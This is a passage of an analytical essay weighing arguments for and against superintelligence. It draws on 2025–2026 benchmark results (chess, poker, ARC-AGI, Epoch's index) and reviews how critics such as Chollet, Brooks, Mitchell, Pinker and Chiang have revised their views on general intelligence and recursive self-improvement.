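Chess is the best evidence for Kelly. The strongest chess program, Stockfish, had an Elo rating of 3652 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), which reports no known language model that had reached competition standard by reasoning in words. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated o3's rating at about 758, only slightly above that of an average player. These ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the gap between them is inexact, but a player with a lead of even 1,000 rating points should score more than 99%. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that specialised engines would beat every leading model "without a doubt".

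The type of network that language models use does not explain why they are bad at chess. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), researchers trained a network with the same design as Meta's Llama language models on chess alone. They estimated its rating at 2630, higher than about 90% of human grandmasters. The same design can therefore play like a grandmaster or a weak club player, depending on what its developers train it to do.

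Goldfeder and LeCun's paper on specialisation uses a different example, AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that any system has finite resources, and that tasks can compete for them during training, so that learning one makes a network worse at another. They conclude that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry is unlikely to match a protein specialist. AlphaFold shows how much a specialist can achieve, but they report no test of it against a language model.

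Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception that weakens Kelly's rule. A general system might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts of its own. Many large models already work somewhat like this, sending each piece of text through only some of their parameters. Nemotron-3-Ultra, for example, has 550 billion parameters but uses 55 billion at a time. They count this as specialisation, although the parts need not correspond to subjects such as chemistry or law. If they are right, a system can have specialised parts and still do everything its users ask.

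A language model can also use a specialized program as a tool. A model that runs the chess engine Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish does. Kelly's prediction that "no one entity" will do everything better than people then depends on whether the model and its tools together count as one entity.

Whether a general machine can beat Stockfish matters little to the debate about superintelligence, because people can't beat it either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which Bostrom accepts that software already surpasses people at many narrow tasks. He writes that the deeper issues arise with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

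### Do abilities rise together in language models?

In 2024, the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests to see whether machines have a counterpart to the general factor in human test scores. The scores correlated positively, and strongly enough to yield a general factor much like the human one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues contrast this with a study by Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

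Abilities do rise together across language models, which counts against Kelly. But this is probably because models differ greatly in how much training they have had, and more training improves most abilities. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, vocabulary is correlated with shoe size because both increase with age.

Suppose that each model's score on any test is $T+u$, where $T$ depends on the amount of training and $u$ is a separate quantity for each test, unrelated to the others. If $T$ has a variance of 1 across the models and each $u$ has a variance of 0.25, the correlation between any two tests is

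$$\frac{1}{1+0.25}=0.8.$$

Among models with the same amount of training, the correlation is zero. There is evidence that scale does contribute to the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. Zhou and colleagues also cite Ruan and colleagues, who explained models' benchmark results by a few underlying capabilities that rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

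Shared training data could produce the same pattern. Developers use much of the same public text, and some train their models on the output of other models, as NVIDIA's researchers did with output from DeepSeek's models. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals. A sample of 591 models may therefore contain far fewer independent cases.

Even if the general factor only measures scale, it gives "smarter than" a clear meaning when a large model beats a small one at nearly everything. But the factor does not show that improving one ability improves the rest.

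#### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses these correlations to give each model a single score. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. For each model $m$ and benchmark $b$, Epoch's formula predicts a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the available results.

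Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the model at 150 should score 27%. Putting models and benchmarks on the same scale lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

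The index assumes that one number per model is enough, so it cannot prove that abilities rise together. If one model is better at mathematics and another at using a computer, the formula treats the difference as error. In a 2025 analysis of what the single number leaves out, Epoch found a second dimension along which models differ. Models at one end were good at long practical tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and models at the other end had the opposite profile. Epoch jokingly called this dimension "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

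#### Nine models at chess and poker

Differences between abilities are easier to see among the best models. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), leading models available in February 2026 played one another at several games without tools. Each pair played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of poker. The chess ratings are relative to the weakest model, so they can't be compared with Stockfish's. The poker results are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets. These are the results for nine of the models.

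| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

The best model at chess lost money at poker, and the two weakest at chess made a profit. The rank correlation between chess and poker results is only about 0.12, although nine models are too few to estimate it well. Chess results agreed better with those in Werewolf, a game of lying and detecting lies, in which the two Gemini models also came top.

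This does not contradict the general factor. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it doesn't predict well who is best in a professional league, where nearly everyone is tall. If the variance of $T$ in the earlier example falls from 1 to 0.05 because all the models have had similar amounts of training, the correlation falls from 0.8 to about 0.17. A general factor can therefore explain most of the difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, but little of the difference between two of the latest models.

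### Jaggedness

Researchers call an ability profile jagged if it combines superhuman results on some tasks with poor results on others that people find easy. Stanford HAI contrasts the gold medal in mathematics with a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Newer models can also be worse at a particular skill. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model, played chess at an estimated rating of about 1700 by predicting the next move, well above the estimate for the much more capable o3.

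A single score hides such differences. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, leads on several difficult benchmarks. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that day that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's lead disappeared four days later, when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index on which both models scored 53.

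Zhou and colleagues propose describing each model by a profile instead. They rate every test question by how much it demands of various abilities and types of knowledge, then measure how a model's success changes as each demand rises. For example, two models might both score 60% on an exam, but one might fail on questions that need obscure facts and the other on questions that need long chains of reasoning. Their profiles would show this difference and help predict how each would do on a new exam. Unlike a general factor, a model's profile does not depend on which other models are in the sample.

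Ability profiles fit Kelly's picture of a space of minds, but they also make his conclusion easier to test. A machine dominates people in Felten's sense only if it exceeds the human level on every scale, so a shortfall in clock reading or handling objects is enough to rule that out. Today's models have uneven abilities and do not yet dominate people in this sense. Their unevenness is weaker evidence about the future, because developers can train a model on a weakness once someone has found it, although weaknesses that nobody has thought to test are harder to fix.

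### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to expose this problem. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a new rule from a few coloured grids. The first version came out in 2019, and no system reached 85% on it until December 2024. In ARC Prize's results, scores on the next two versions rose much faster.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
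| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can complete every game. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored close to zero, even though scores on ARC-AGI-2 were already rising quickly. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

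Each new version has therefore exposed a large gap between people and models, and each time developers have closed most of it. The models' near-zero initial scores suggest that earlier gains were partly specific to the earlier puzzles. The quick improvement that followed makes it hard to argue that language models are incapable of this type of task, but it doesn't show whether a model could close the next gap without its developers' help.

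Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill from given priors and experience, so it cannot be read from these scores, which mainly measure skill. For example, suppose two systems face equally difficult puzzles, with the difficulty set at 1. The first scores 45% with priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.2, so its intelligence is $0.45/(0.2+0.2)\approx1.13$. The second scores 90% with the same priors but ten times as much experience, so its score is twice as high but its intelligence is lower, at $0.9/(0.2+2)\approx0.41$. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for real systems because developers seldom disclose how much their models practised on similar puzzles.

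ARC-AGI-3 partly measures efficiency, because a system loses marks if it needs more moves than people do. The score covers learning during the game but not what the model learned beforehand.

The priors are uncertain too. ARC Prize obtained the 62.7% figure with its standard harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. Chollet's definition counts help that engineers built in before the test as part of a system's priors. Good's and Bostrom's definitions concern what a machine can do, so the source of the help doesn't matter.

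### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In an October 2023 essay for *Noema*, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was already here. They pointed out that one model could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages, and could pick up a new task from instructions. They compared the models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many flaws.

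The comparison with ENIAC usefully separates how general a system is from how well it performs. ENIAC was far slower than a modern calculator, but engineers could set it up for very different calculations. If language models were general in this sense by 2023, Chollet was wrong to say that general intelligence does not exist. But no intelligence explosion followed, so this kind of generality is not enough to start one.

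In 2026 Chen and colleagues made a stronger claim in the *Nature* article "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Part of their evidence was that models had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is the longer version of a reply that he published in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro.

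They object that the Turing test is easy to game. Eugene Goostman, a much simpler chatbot, reportedly passed it by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. More generally, they argue that developers train models for the benchmarks, and that very different processes can produce the same output. Pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about other things.

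Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material. The models therefore differ from people in what they do as well as in how they do it, and this difference could cause real harm.

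Marcus and his co-authors are less convincing when they appeal to hidden processes. They complain that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the older standard. But under that definition, intelligence depends only on the rewards an agent earns across many environments, not on how it earns them. The definition supports their demand for reliability in new situations, but not their objection to judging intelligence by behaviour.

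They also wrote that language models struggle with long tasks, but the time horizons METR measured kept rising that spring. Their point that models depend on people to set, check and correct their work has held up better, judging by OpenAI's figures on how often its agents need human help.

#### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun denies that even people have general intelligence. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains "are in fact extremely general". Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

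LeCun and his co-authors answered in their 2026 paper that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A small calculation supports them. A grid of 10 by 10 cells, each black or white, can show $2^{100}$ different pictures, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. There are $2^{2^{100}}$ possible rules for assigning yes or no to each picture. If a brain stores $10^{15}$ bits, it has at most $2^{10^{15}}$ states, so the fraction of these rules it could ever follow, written as a decimal, has about $4\times10^{29}$ zeros after the decimal point.

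The calculation is correct but applies equally to any machine anyone could build. Almost all of those rules are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to learn, so a machine loses nothing useful by lacking them. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because even a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory can run any program, including any program that learns. Neither standard distinguishes a person from a squirrel or a language model from a chess engine. It is more useful to ask how much of the work that matters to people a system can do or learn to do, and the two sides disagree less about that than they appear to.

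Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player in history, is not good at chess compared with computers, and that people think he is brilliant because they compare him with other people. This argument also supports the case for superintelligence, because it means that human ability is not a natural limit.

LeCun's doubts about language models are separate from his doubts about generality. He and his co-authors argue that a model that produces text one piece at a time accumulates errors. If each step has a chance $e$ of going wrong, the chance of completing $n$ steps correctly is $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at 1%, a model would complete 500 steps correctly only 0.7% of the time. But the formula leaves out the possibility of correcting a mistake, and o3 was already testing and correcting its own programs in 2025. A model with the 16-hour horizon that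 METR reported must either make very few mistakes or correct most of those it makes.

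## What the critics said after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The critics formed their views before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, and most have since commented on such models. Several have changed their minds about when human-level AI will arrive or about particular abilities, but few have changed their minds about the underlying concepts. For example, a critic might now expect human-level AI in ten years rather than a century, but still think "superintelligence" is a meaningless word.

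### Hofstadter's reversal

Among the critics, Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind most clearly. A cognitive scientist at Indiana University and Mitchell's doctoral adviser, he had doubted for decades that machines would soon think. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, which Deep Blue later disproved. He was still dismissive of language models in June 2022, when he reported in The Economist that GPT-3 had given a date for the second time someone transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt.

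In a podcast interview a year later, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines to rival people were very far off. Now he expected them to overtake humanity soon, and to become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. His theory of thought had changed as well as his dates. Hofstadter had long argued that a mind depends on loops in which a system perceives itself, and he said he would not have expected deep thinking from a network that passes signals in only one direction. (A language model does have a loop of a kind, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input.)

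Douglas Hofstadter's reversal is evidence that the models did better than one carefully developed theory of the mind predicted. But he was describing his shock, and he offered no new argument for an intelligence explosion. In July 2023 he also complained in The Atlantic about the prose of an essay that GPT-4 had written in imitation of him.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has kept the fullest record of any of the critics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which he thought something would not happen. Some give a year by which he thought it would, and a few are labelled "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

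In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asks whether he saw large language models coming and answers, "No and yes." In 2018 he had predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the paper that introduced the Transformer had appeared in June 2017. But he had no idea that it would be language models, and at the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

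The "yes" is generous, because Brooks was predicting what would come after deep learning, and language models are deep learning. He explains in the same review that they use the same sort of network as earlier systems, with many more layers. He was right about when the excitement would come, but he had expected it to come from a different technology.

#### What the list leaves out

Only two of the 14 items on robotics and AI concern what software will be able to do. Six are about robots, such as one that can find its way around a cluttered home, and the other six are about what researchers, journalists or investors will think or say. One software item is a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not fall into obvious patterns, which Brooks expected to be in use in 2025. He now says he was too optimistic, because language models still need something like a memory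 of past events. The other is an AI system with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse, which he does not expect before 2030.

None of the confirmed predictions on the list, therefore, said that AI software would be unable to do something by a given date. Brooks set no date for a program that could write working code or prove a new theorem, and he included nothing about superintelligence or self-improvement. His good record on other subjects is a reason to take his judgement seriously, but it doesn't test his view of an intelligence explosion.

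Many of the items can also be wrong only if the thing arrives early. "Not before 2028" is right even if it never arrives. Brooks admits this. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but because he wrote "no earlier than", he expects to be able to mark them as "not wrong". These predictions are still a fair test of the people he was arguing with, who had promised these things much sooner.

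#### The mid-2026 review

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks judged seven more predictions before their dates had passed. Three concern cars, two robots and two spaceflight. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He had also predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He says nobody has yet reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks.

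Calling such items early carries little risk. For driverless taxis in 50 large US cities, he made the test harder for himself by counting services in which remote staff can intervene, and still thought that Waymo, the leading company, could not grow from ten cities to 50 in a year. He got one of the seven wrong. He had expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but neither of the two companies in the business is flying. He has 19 predictions left, five of them marked "not in my lifetime".

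The taxis are also new evidence for his distinction between performance and competence. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked many junctions. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests for confirmation created a backlog. Someone who had watched one car cross a dark junction would probably have thought it more independent than it was.

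#### Language models and the decade to 2036

Brooks still has a low opinion of language models' understanding. He writes that they produce "something that sounds like an answer" because they have learned which word is likely to come next rather than facts about the world. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a compiler for Apple's M1 chips, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that did not exist. He thinks more training will not necessarily help, but "boxing things in" will.

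He applied this view in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, first posted in March 2025. Brooks expects developers to surround language models with mechanisms that restrict them, and thinks models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be the key to good products. He also expects several candidates to replace today's crude artificial neurons, but no clear winner by 2036. The other three predictions concern quantum computers, driverless cars and humanoid robots, whose dexterity he says will "remain pathetic" compared with human hands.

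These are harder to score than the 2018 list because most don't include a number. In January 2026, he made his one concession about language models, writing that coding assistants had made real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field". This matters more for the intelligence explosion than he suggests. AI systems are programs, so programming is one of the few narrow fields in which progress could feed back into AI itself.

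### Chollet from 2019 to 2026

Chollet has changed his position more than Brooks has. In 2019 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that recursive self-improvement was "absolutely a real thing", and that science was the best existing example. Science produces better computers and instruments, which help scientists do more science. Yet he argued that scientific progress was not exploding, because science was consuming exponentially more resources to produce a steady output.

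Chollet's 2017 essay offered little more than impressions to support the claim that scientific output had stayed steady. On the podcast, he cited an attempt by the physicist Michael Nielsen to measure it, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries over more than a century. Chollet said the results were flat in every discipline. These ratings are better evidence than his own impression of physics, but they cover only major discoveries and so miss any growth in the number of small ones. They also measure a feedback loop in which people had to do the thinking.

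#### From "dead end" to adaptation

By June 2024, Chollet's main target was the belief that larger language models would lead to artificial general intelligence. That month, he and Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for progress on his ARC puzzles. He said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that people who expected general intelligence from bigger models were "confusing skill and intelligence". In a remark reprinted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (October 2026), he also said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", because language models had drawn money away from other approaches.

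In his earlier essay, he had said that there was no such thing as general intelligence. He later used the term to mean the ability to adapt to new situations, not the ability to solve every possible problem, and complained that language models lacked it. In posts quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that the point of general intelligence is to deal with novelty and uncertainty.

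Six months later, OpenAI's o3 did well on the original ARC puzzles. Chollet gave his explanation in a 2025 talk, summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He said that making models bigger had barely helped, since even GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%, while people scored above 95%. He credited the progress to "test-time adaptation", in which a system changes its own state while it works on a new problem, for example by writing out a chain of reasoning or searching for a program that solves it. He said that a specialised version of o3 now matched human performance on the original puzzles but scored only 1% or 2% on the next set.

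Chollet was right that size alone was not enough. But o3 was a language model with further training, so the approach he had described as a dead end turned out to be part of the solution. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen before.

He has not withdrawn his criticism of scaling. The abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet 2025), states that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The introduction to his March interview on the Lightcone podcast (Lightcone 2026) said that today's systems might be hitting limits and that general intelligence might require a fundamentally different approach.

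Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, and the best models scored below 1%, Chollet also said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. The best score on the standard version passed 60% within six months. By his criterion, the models made real progress in 2026, although it is not known how much of it came from practice on similar puzzles.

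#### A self-extending library

Chollet is now trying to build a system that improves itself. According to the Decoder article, his laboratory, Ndea, plans to combine neural networks with a search for programs. A network suggests promising building blocks for a new problem, and the search assembles them into a program. If the program contains a useful new idea, the system adds that idea to a library for use on later problems.

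A small example shows why he thinks this could work. With 100 building blocks, there are $100^5$, or ten billion, possible programs of five steps. If the network can narrow the choice to five blocks at each step, only $5^5=3{,}125$ remain. A growing library also makes programs shorter. If the system stores three of the steps as one new block, it can write the same program in three steps, and even without the network it has only $101^3$, or about a million, programs of that length to search.

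But every new block also adds an option at each step. A library of 10,000 blocks would allow a trillion three-step programs, so the network would have to get better at choosing as the library grew. Whether such a system speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. Building one is consistent with what Chollet said in 2019, since he never denied that systems can improve themselves, only that this would lead to an intelligence explosion.

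#### The round ball

Chollet also makes a new argument against boundless intelligence in a 2026 post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He says people wrongly imagine intelligence as a quantity like height, and so think a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because once a ball is nearly round, further improvements are marginal.

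Suppose a puzzle's hidden rule is equally likely to be any of 1,024 rules, and each example eliminates half of the remaining ones. Since $2^{10}=1{,}024$, even a perfect learner needs ten examples to be certain. A person who needs 12 is already close to this limit, so a machine could do better by at most two examples.

This is a sound argument about learning from few examples, and it fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency, but it is not an argument against superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A machine that also needed 12 examples, but read them a million times faster and never forgot a rule, could outperform people at most intellectual work. Chollet answers that people can mostly get such advantages from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them roughly seven at a time and will miss patterns that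 involve all of them. His example is protein structure, which people failed to predict for decades before AlphaFold.

Chollet could fairly call AlphaFold an external tool too, because people built it and use it. But if every machine counts as a human tool, so does a machine that outdoes unaided people at everything, and his claim would no longer rule it out. Also, nobody has measured how close people are to the limit. This is easy to calculate in the puzzle above because the number of rules is known, but nobody can list the possible rules of the real world or say how much of the answer people are born with.

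### Pinker and Aaronson on scaling

In June 2022, Aaronson published an exchange with Pinker on his blog about whether larger models would lead to artificial general intelligence. Pinker thought the question was badly posed because he found the idea of general intelligence meaningless, except as the general factor in test scores. He compared that factor to horsepower, which is a useful measure of cars but does not explain how they move. He wrote that most definitions of AGI are either circular, defining it as being smarter than people, or mystical, giving it the power to solve any problem. Aaronson, who had just begun a year's work at OpenAI, thought that what such systems accomplish could settle the issue, and he was less willing to rule out surprises from scaling.

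Pinker proposed that intelligence is something like the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. That is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, and it weakens his case. If one machine attains almost every goal people care about better than people do, it is more intelligent than they are in a sense that is neither circular nor mystical. Pinker can still object that no single mechanism would explain the machine's success, but the machine could be powerful without one.

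ChatGPT changed Steven Pinker's view of what statistical learning can achieve. In February 2023 he told the Harvard Gazette that, like most people, he would not have guessed that a system trained on patterns in text could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. He called it an alien intelligence, capable of astonishing feats but not in the way that human minds are. He still considered "general intelligence" a confused idea.

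### Mitchell and jagged intelligence

Mitchell set out her criticism most systematically in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which appeared after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT. She listed four fallacies that lead researchers to expect human-level AI too soon.

1. Progress in narrow AI is progress towards general AI.
2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
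3. Words such as "learn" and "understand" mean the same for machines as for people.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain.

She illustrated the first fallacy by repeating a joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Language models have weakened this part of her argument the most. Developers trained them on the narrow task of predicting the next word, and got systems that could translate, program and answer questions about biology. Her point about the second fallacy has held up much better, since models can win medals in mathematics while robots struggle with housework.

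Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review on 8 June 2026. She now accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and improved weather forecasts. She also accepts that language captures an enormous amount of information about the world, but argues that the models' strange errors show that their picture of the world is not like ours. People who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but a model may do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same.

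One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is $44+58+88=190$, but a solver that wrongly subtracts the 5 smaller kiwis gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

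The experiment is a good test of whether a model understands a question, but the models in it were at least a year old when Mitchell's essay appeared, and the field changes quickly. Her claim that the failures "have not gone away" is therefore better supported for jaggedness in general than for this weakness. Her quotation from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who wants to build superintelligence, is stronger evidence. He said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

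Mitchell still makes her 2019 argument about bodies and emotions. She writes that people are curious, intervene in the world and care about the consequences, whereas a language model has no body, no concept of itself and no desires of its own. She says most AI researchers treat intelligence as separable from these things. The olympiad medals suggest that much of it is, but they do not show that all of it is, and many of the tasks that remain hardest for machines involve bodies or long dealings with other people.

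She has also added to her case Farrell and Gopnik's view that language models are a cultural technology, like print or the library. If so, their effects will spread over time instead of arriving all at once. She thinks the name "artificial intelligence" encourages people to picture a mind. Two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, preferred "complex information processing". She writes that a scientist who pictures a language model as an individual mind may find it natural to give it an IQ test.

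Mitchell's strongest argument about timing is the record of earlier forecasts. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell explains that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks, so a system can pass tests on all the tasks and still be unable to do the job. She applies this to a January 2026 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do.

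The distinction between tasks and jobs is sound, and it fits Anthropic's finding that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research work in August. But Mitchell only gives examples of forecasts that failed because they were too early, and forecasters can also be too late, as Hofstadter and Pinker found.

### Kelly, Walsh and Cegłowski

Kelly welcomed the new systems without changing his view of intelligence. In 2023 he described them as universal personal interns, whose work is useful but needs checking. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), an essay on The Technium, he compared present ideas of intelligence to early ideas of electricity, which were confidently held and mostly wrong, and suggested that intelligence is a compound of many simpler elements of cognition. The essay repeats his 2017 argument, using an analogy to chemistry instead of a space of minds. It omits his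 mistaken prediction that a general-purpose system could not do anything very well.

Walsh had less to revise, because he had always expected machines to overtake people. In 2016 he estimated that this would take 30 or 40 years, which meant 2046 at the earliest. His 2018 book *2062* gave a later date, the year by which experts he surveyed thought machines had an even chance of matching people. *Faking It* (2023), written after ChatGPT appeared, argues that AI imitates human intelligence but works very differently. This argument doesn't affect his objections to an intelligence explosion, which concern how quickly improvements run out.

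Cegłowski's 2016 talk is still his main statement on superintelligence. He has since criticized another of the technology industry's ambitions, arguing in *Why Not Mars* (2023) against sending people to Mars. His objections to superintelligence therefore have to be judged as he first made them, and his claim that neural networks have nothing to tweak has held up worst.

### The case restated

Other writers took up the argument after GPT-3. The best known is Ted Chiang, a science-fiction author, whose essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* appeared in The New Yorker in March 2021. Chiang doubted that being intelligent enables anyone to create greater intelligence. He observed that scientists cannot make people much cleverer and don't fully understand even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

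His most original example is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. In the example, a programmer has a slow compiler that also produces slow programs, and writes the code for a better compiler.

1. The old compiler translates the new one's code. The result runs slowly, because the old compiler made it, but the programs it produces are fast.
2. The new compiler then translates its own code. Now it runs fast too.
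3. If it translates its own code again, it gets exactly the same program, and the improvement stops.

A compiler can improve itself once, but further progress requires someone to think of a better design. Chiang is right about compilers, and his example is a useful answer to anyone who thinks a program gets better merely by working on itself. It does not cover a program that can also think of better designs. Anthropic's models now do this for some training code, though people still choose the goal. Chiang's roundworm example is weaker, because developers have repeatedly built better language models without understanding how the earlier ones work.

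Like Chollet, Chiang thought that recursive self-improvement does happen in human civilisation as a whole, through tools and ideas that people pass on. Both wrote before AI systems did much of the work of building their successors.

*Lossy self-improvement*, a later version of the argument published by Interconnects, accepts that models will become central to AI development and are getting substantially better at every narrow task in it. But it argues that friction will prevent an explosion, because the more agents and computing power a company uses, "the more loss and repetition shows up". In the economic model of self-improvement, repetition lowers $\lambda$, the exponent that relates research effort to progress. Doubling the number of agents makes progress 52% faster if $\lambda$ is 0.6, but only 23% faster if it is 0.3. If $\beta$, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, that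 drop in $\lambda$ lowers the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress slows down instead of speeding up.

This objection is more useful than most made before 2020, because a company could test it by doubling its agents on some projects and comparing the results. Like the case for an explosion, it is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows the value of $\lambda$ for AI agents.

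Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. He wrote on 17 November, two days before Anthropic was due to start trading on the stock market and less than two weeks after METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Salvaggio notes that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence from the published report.

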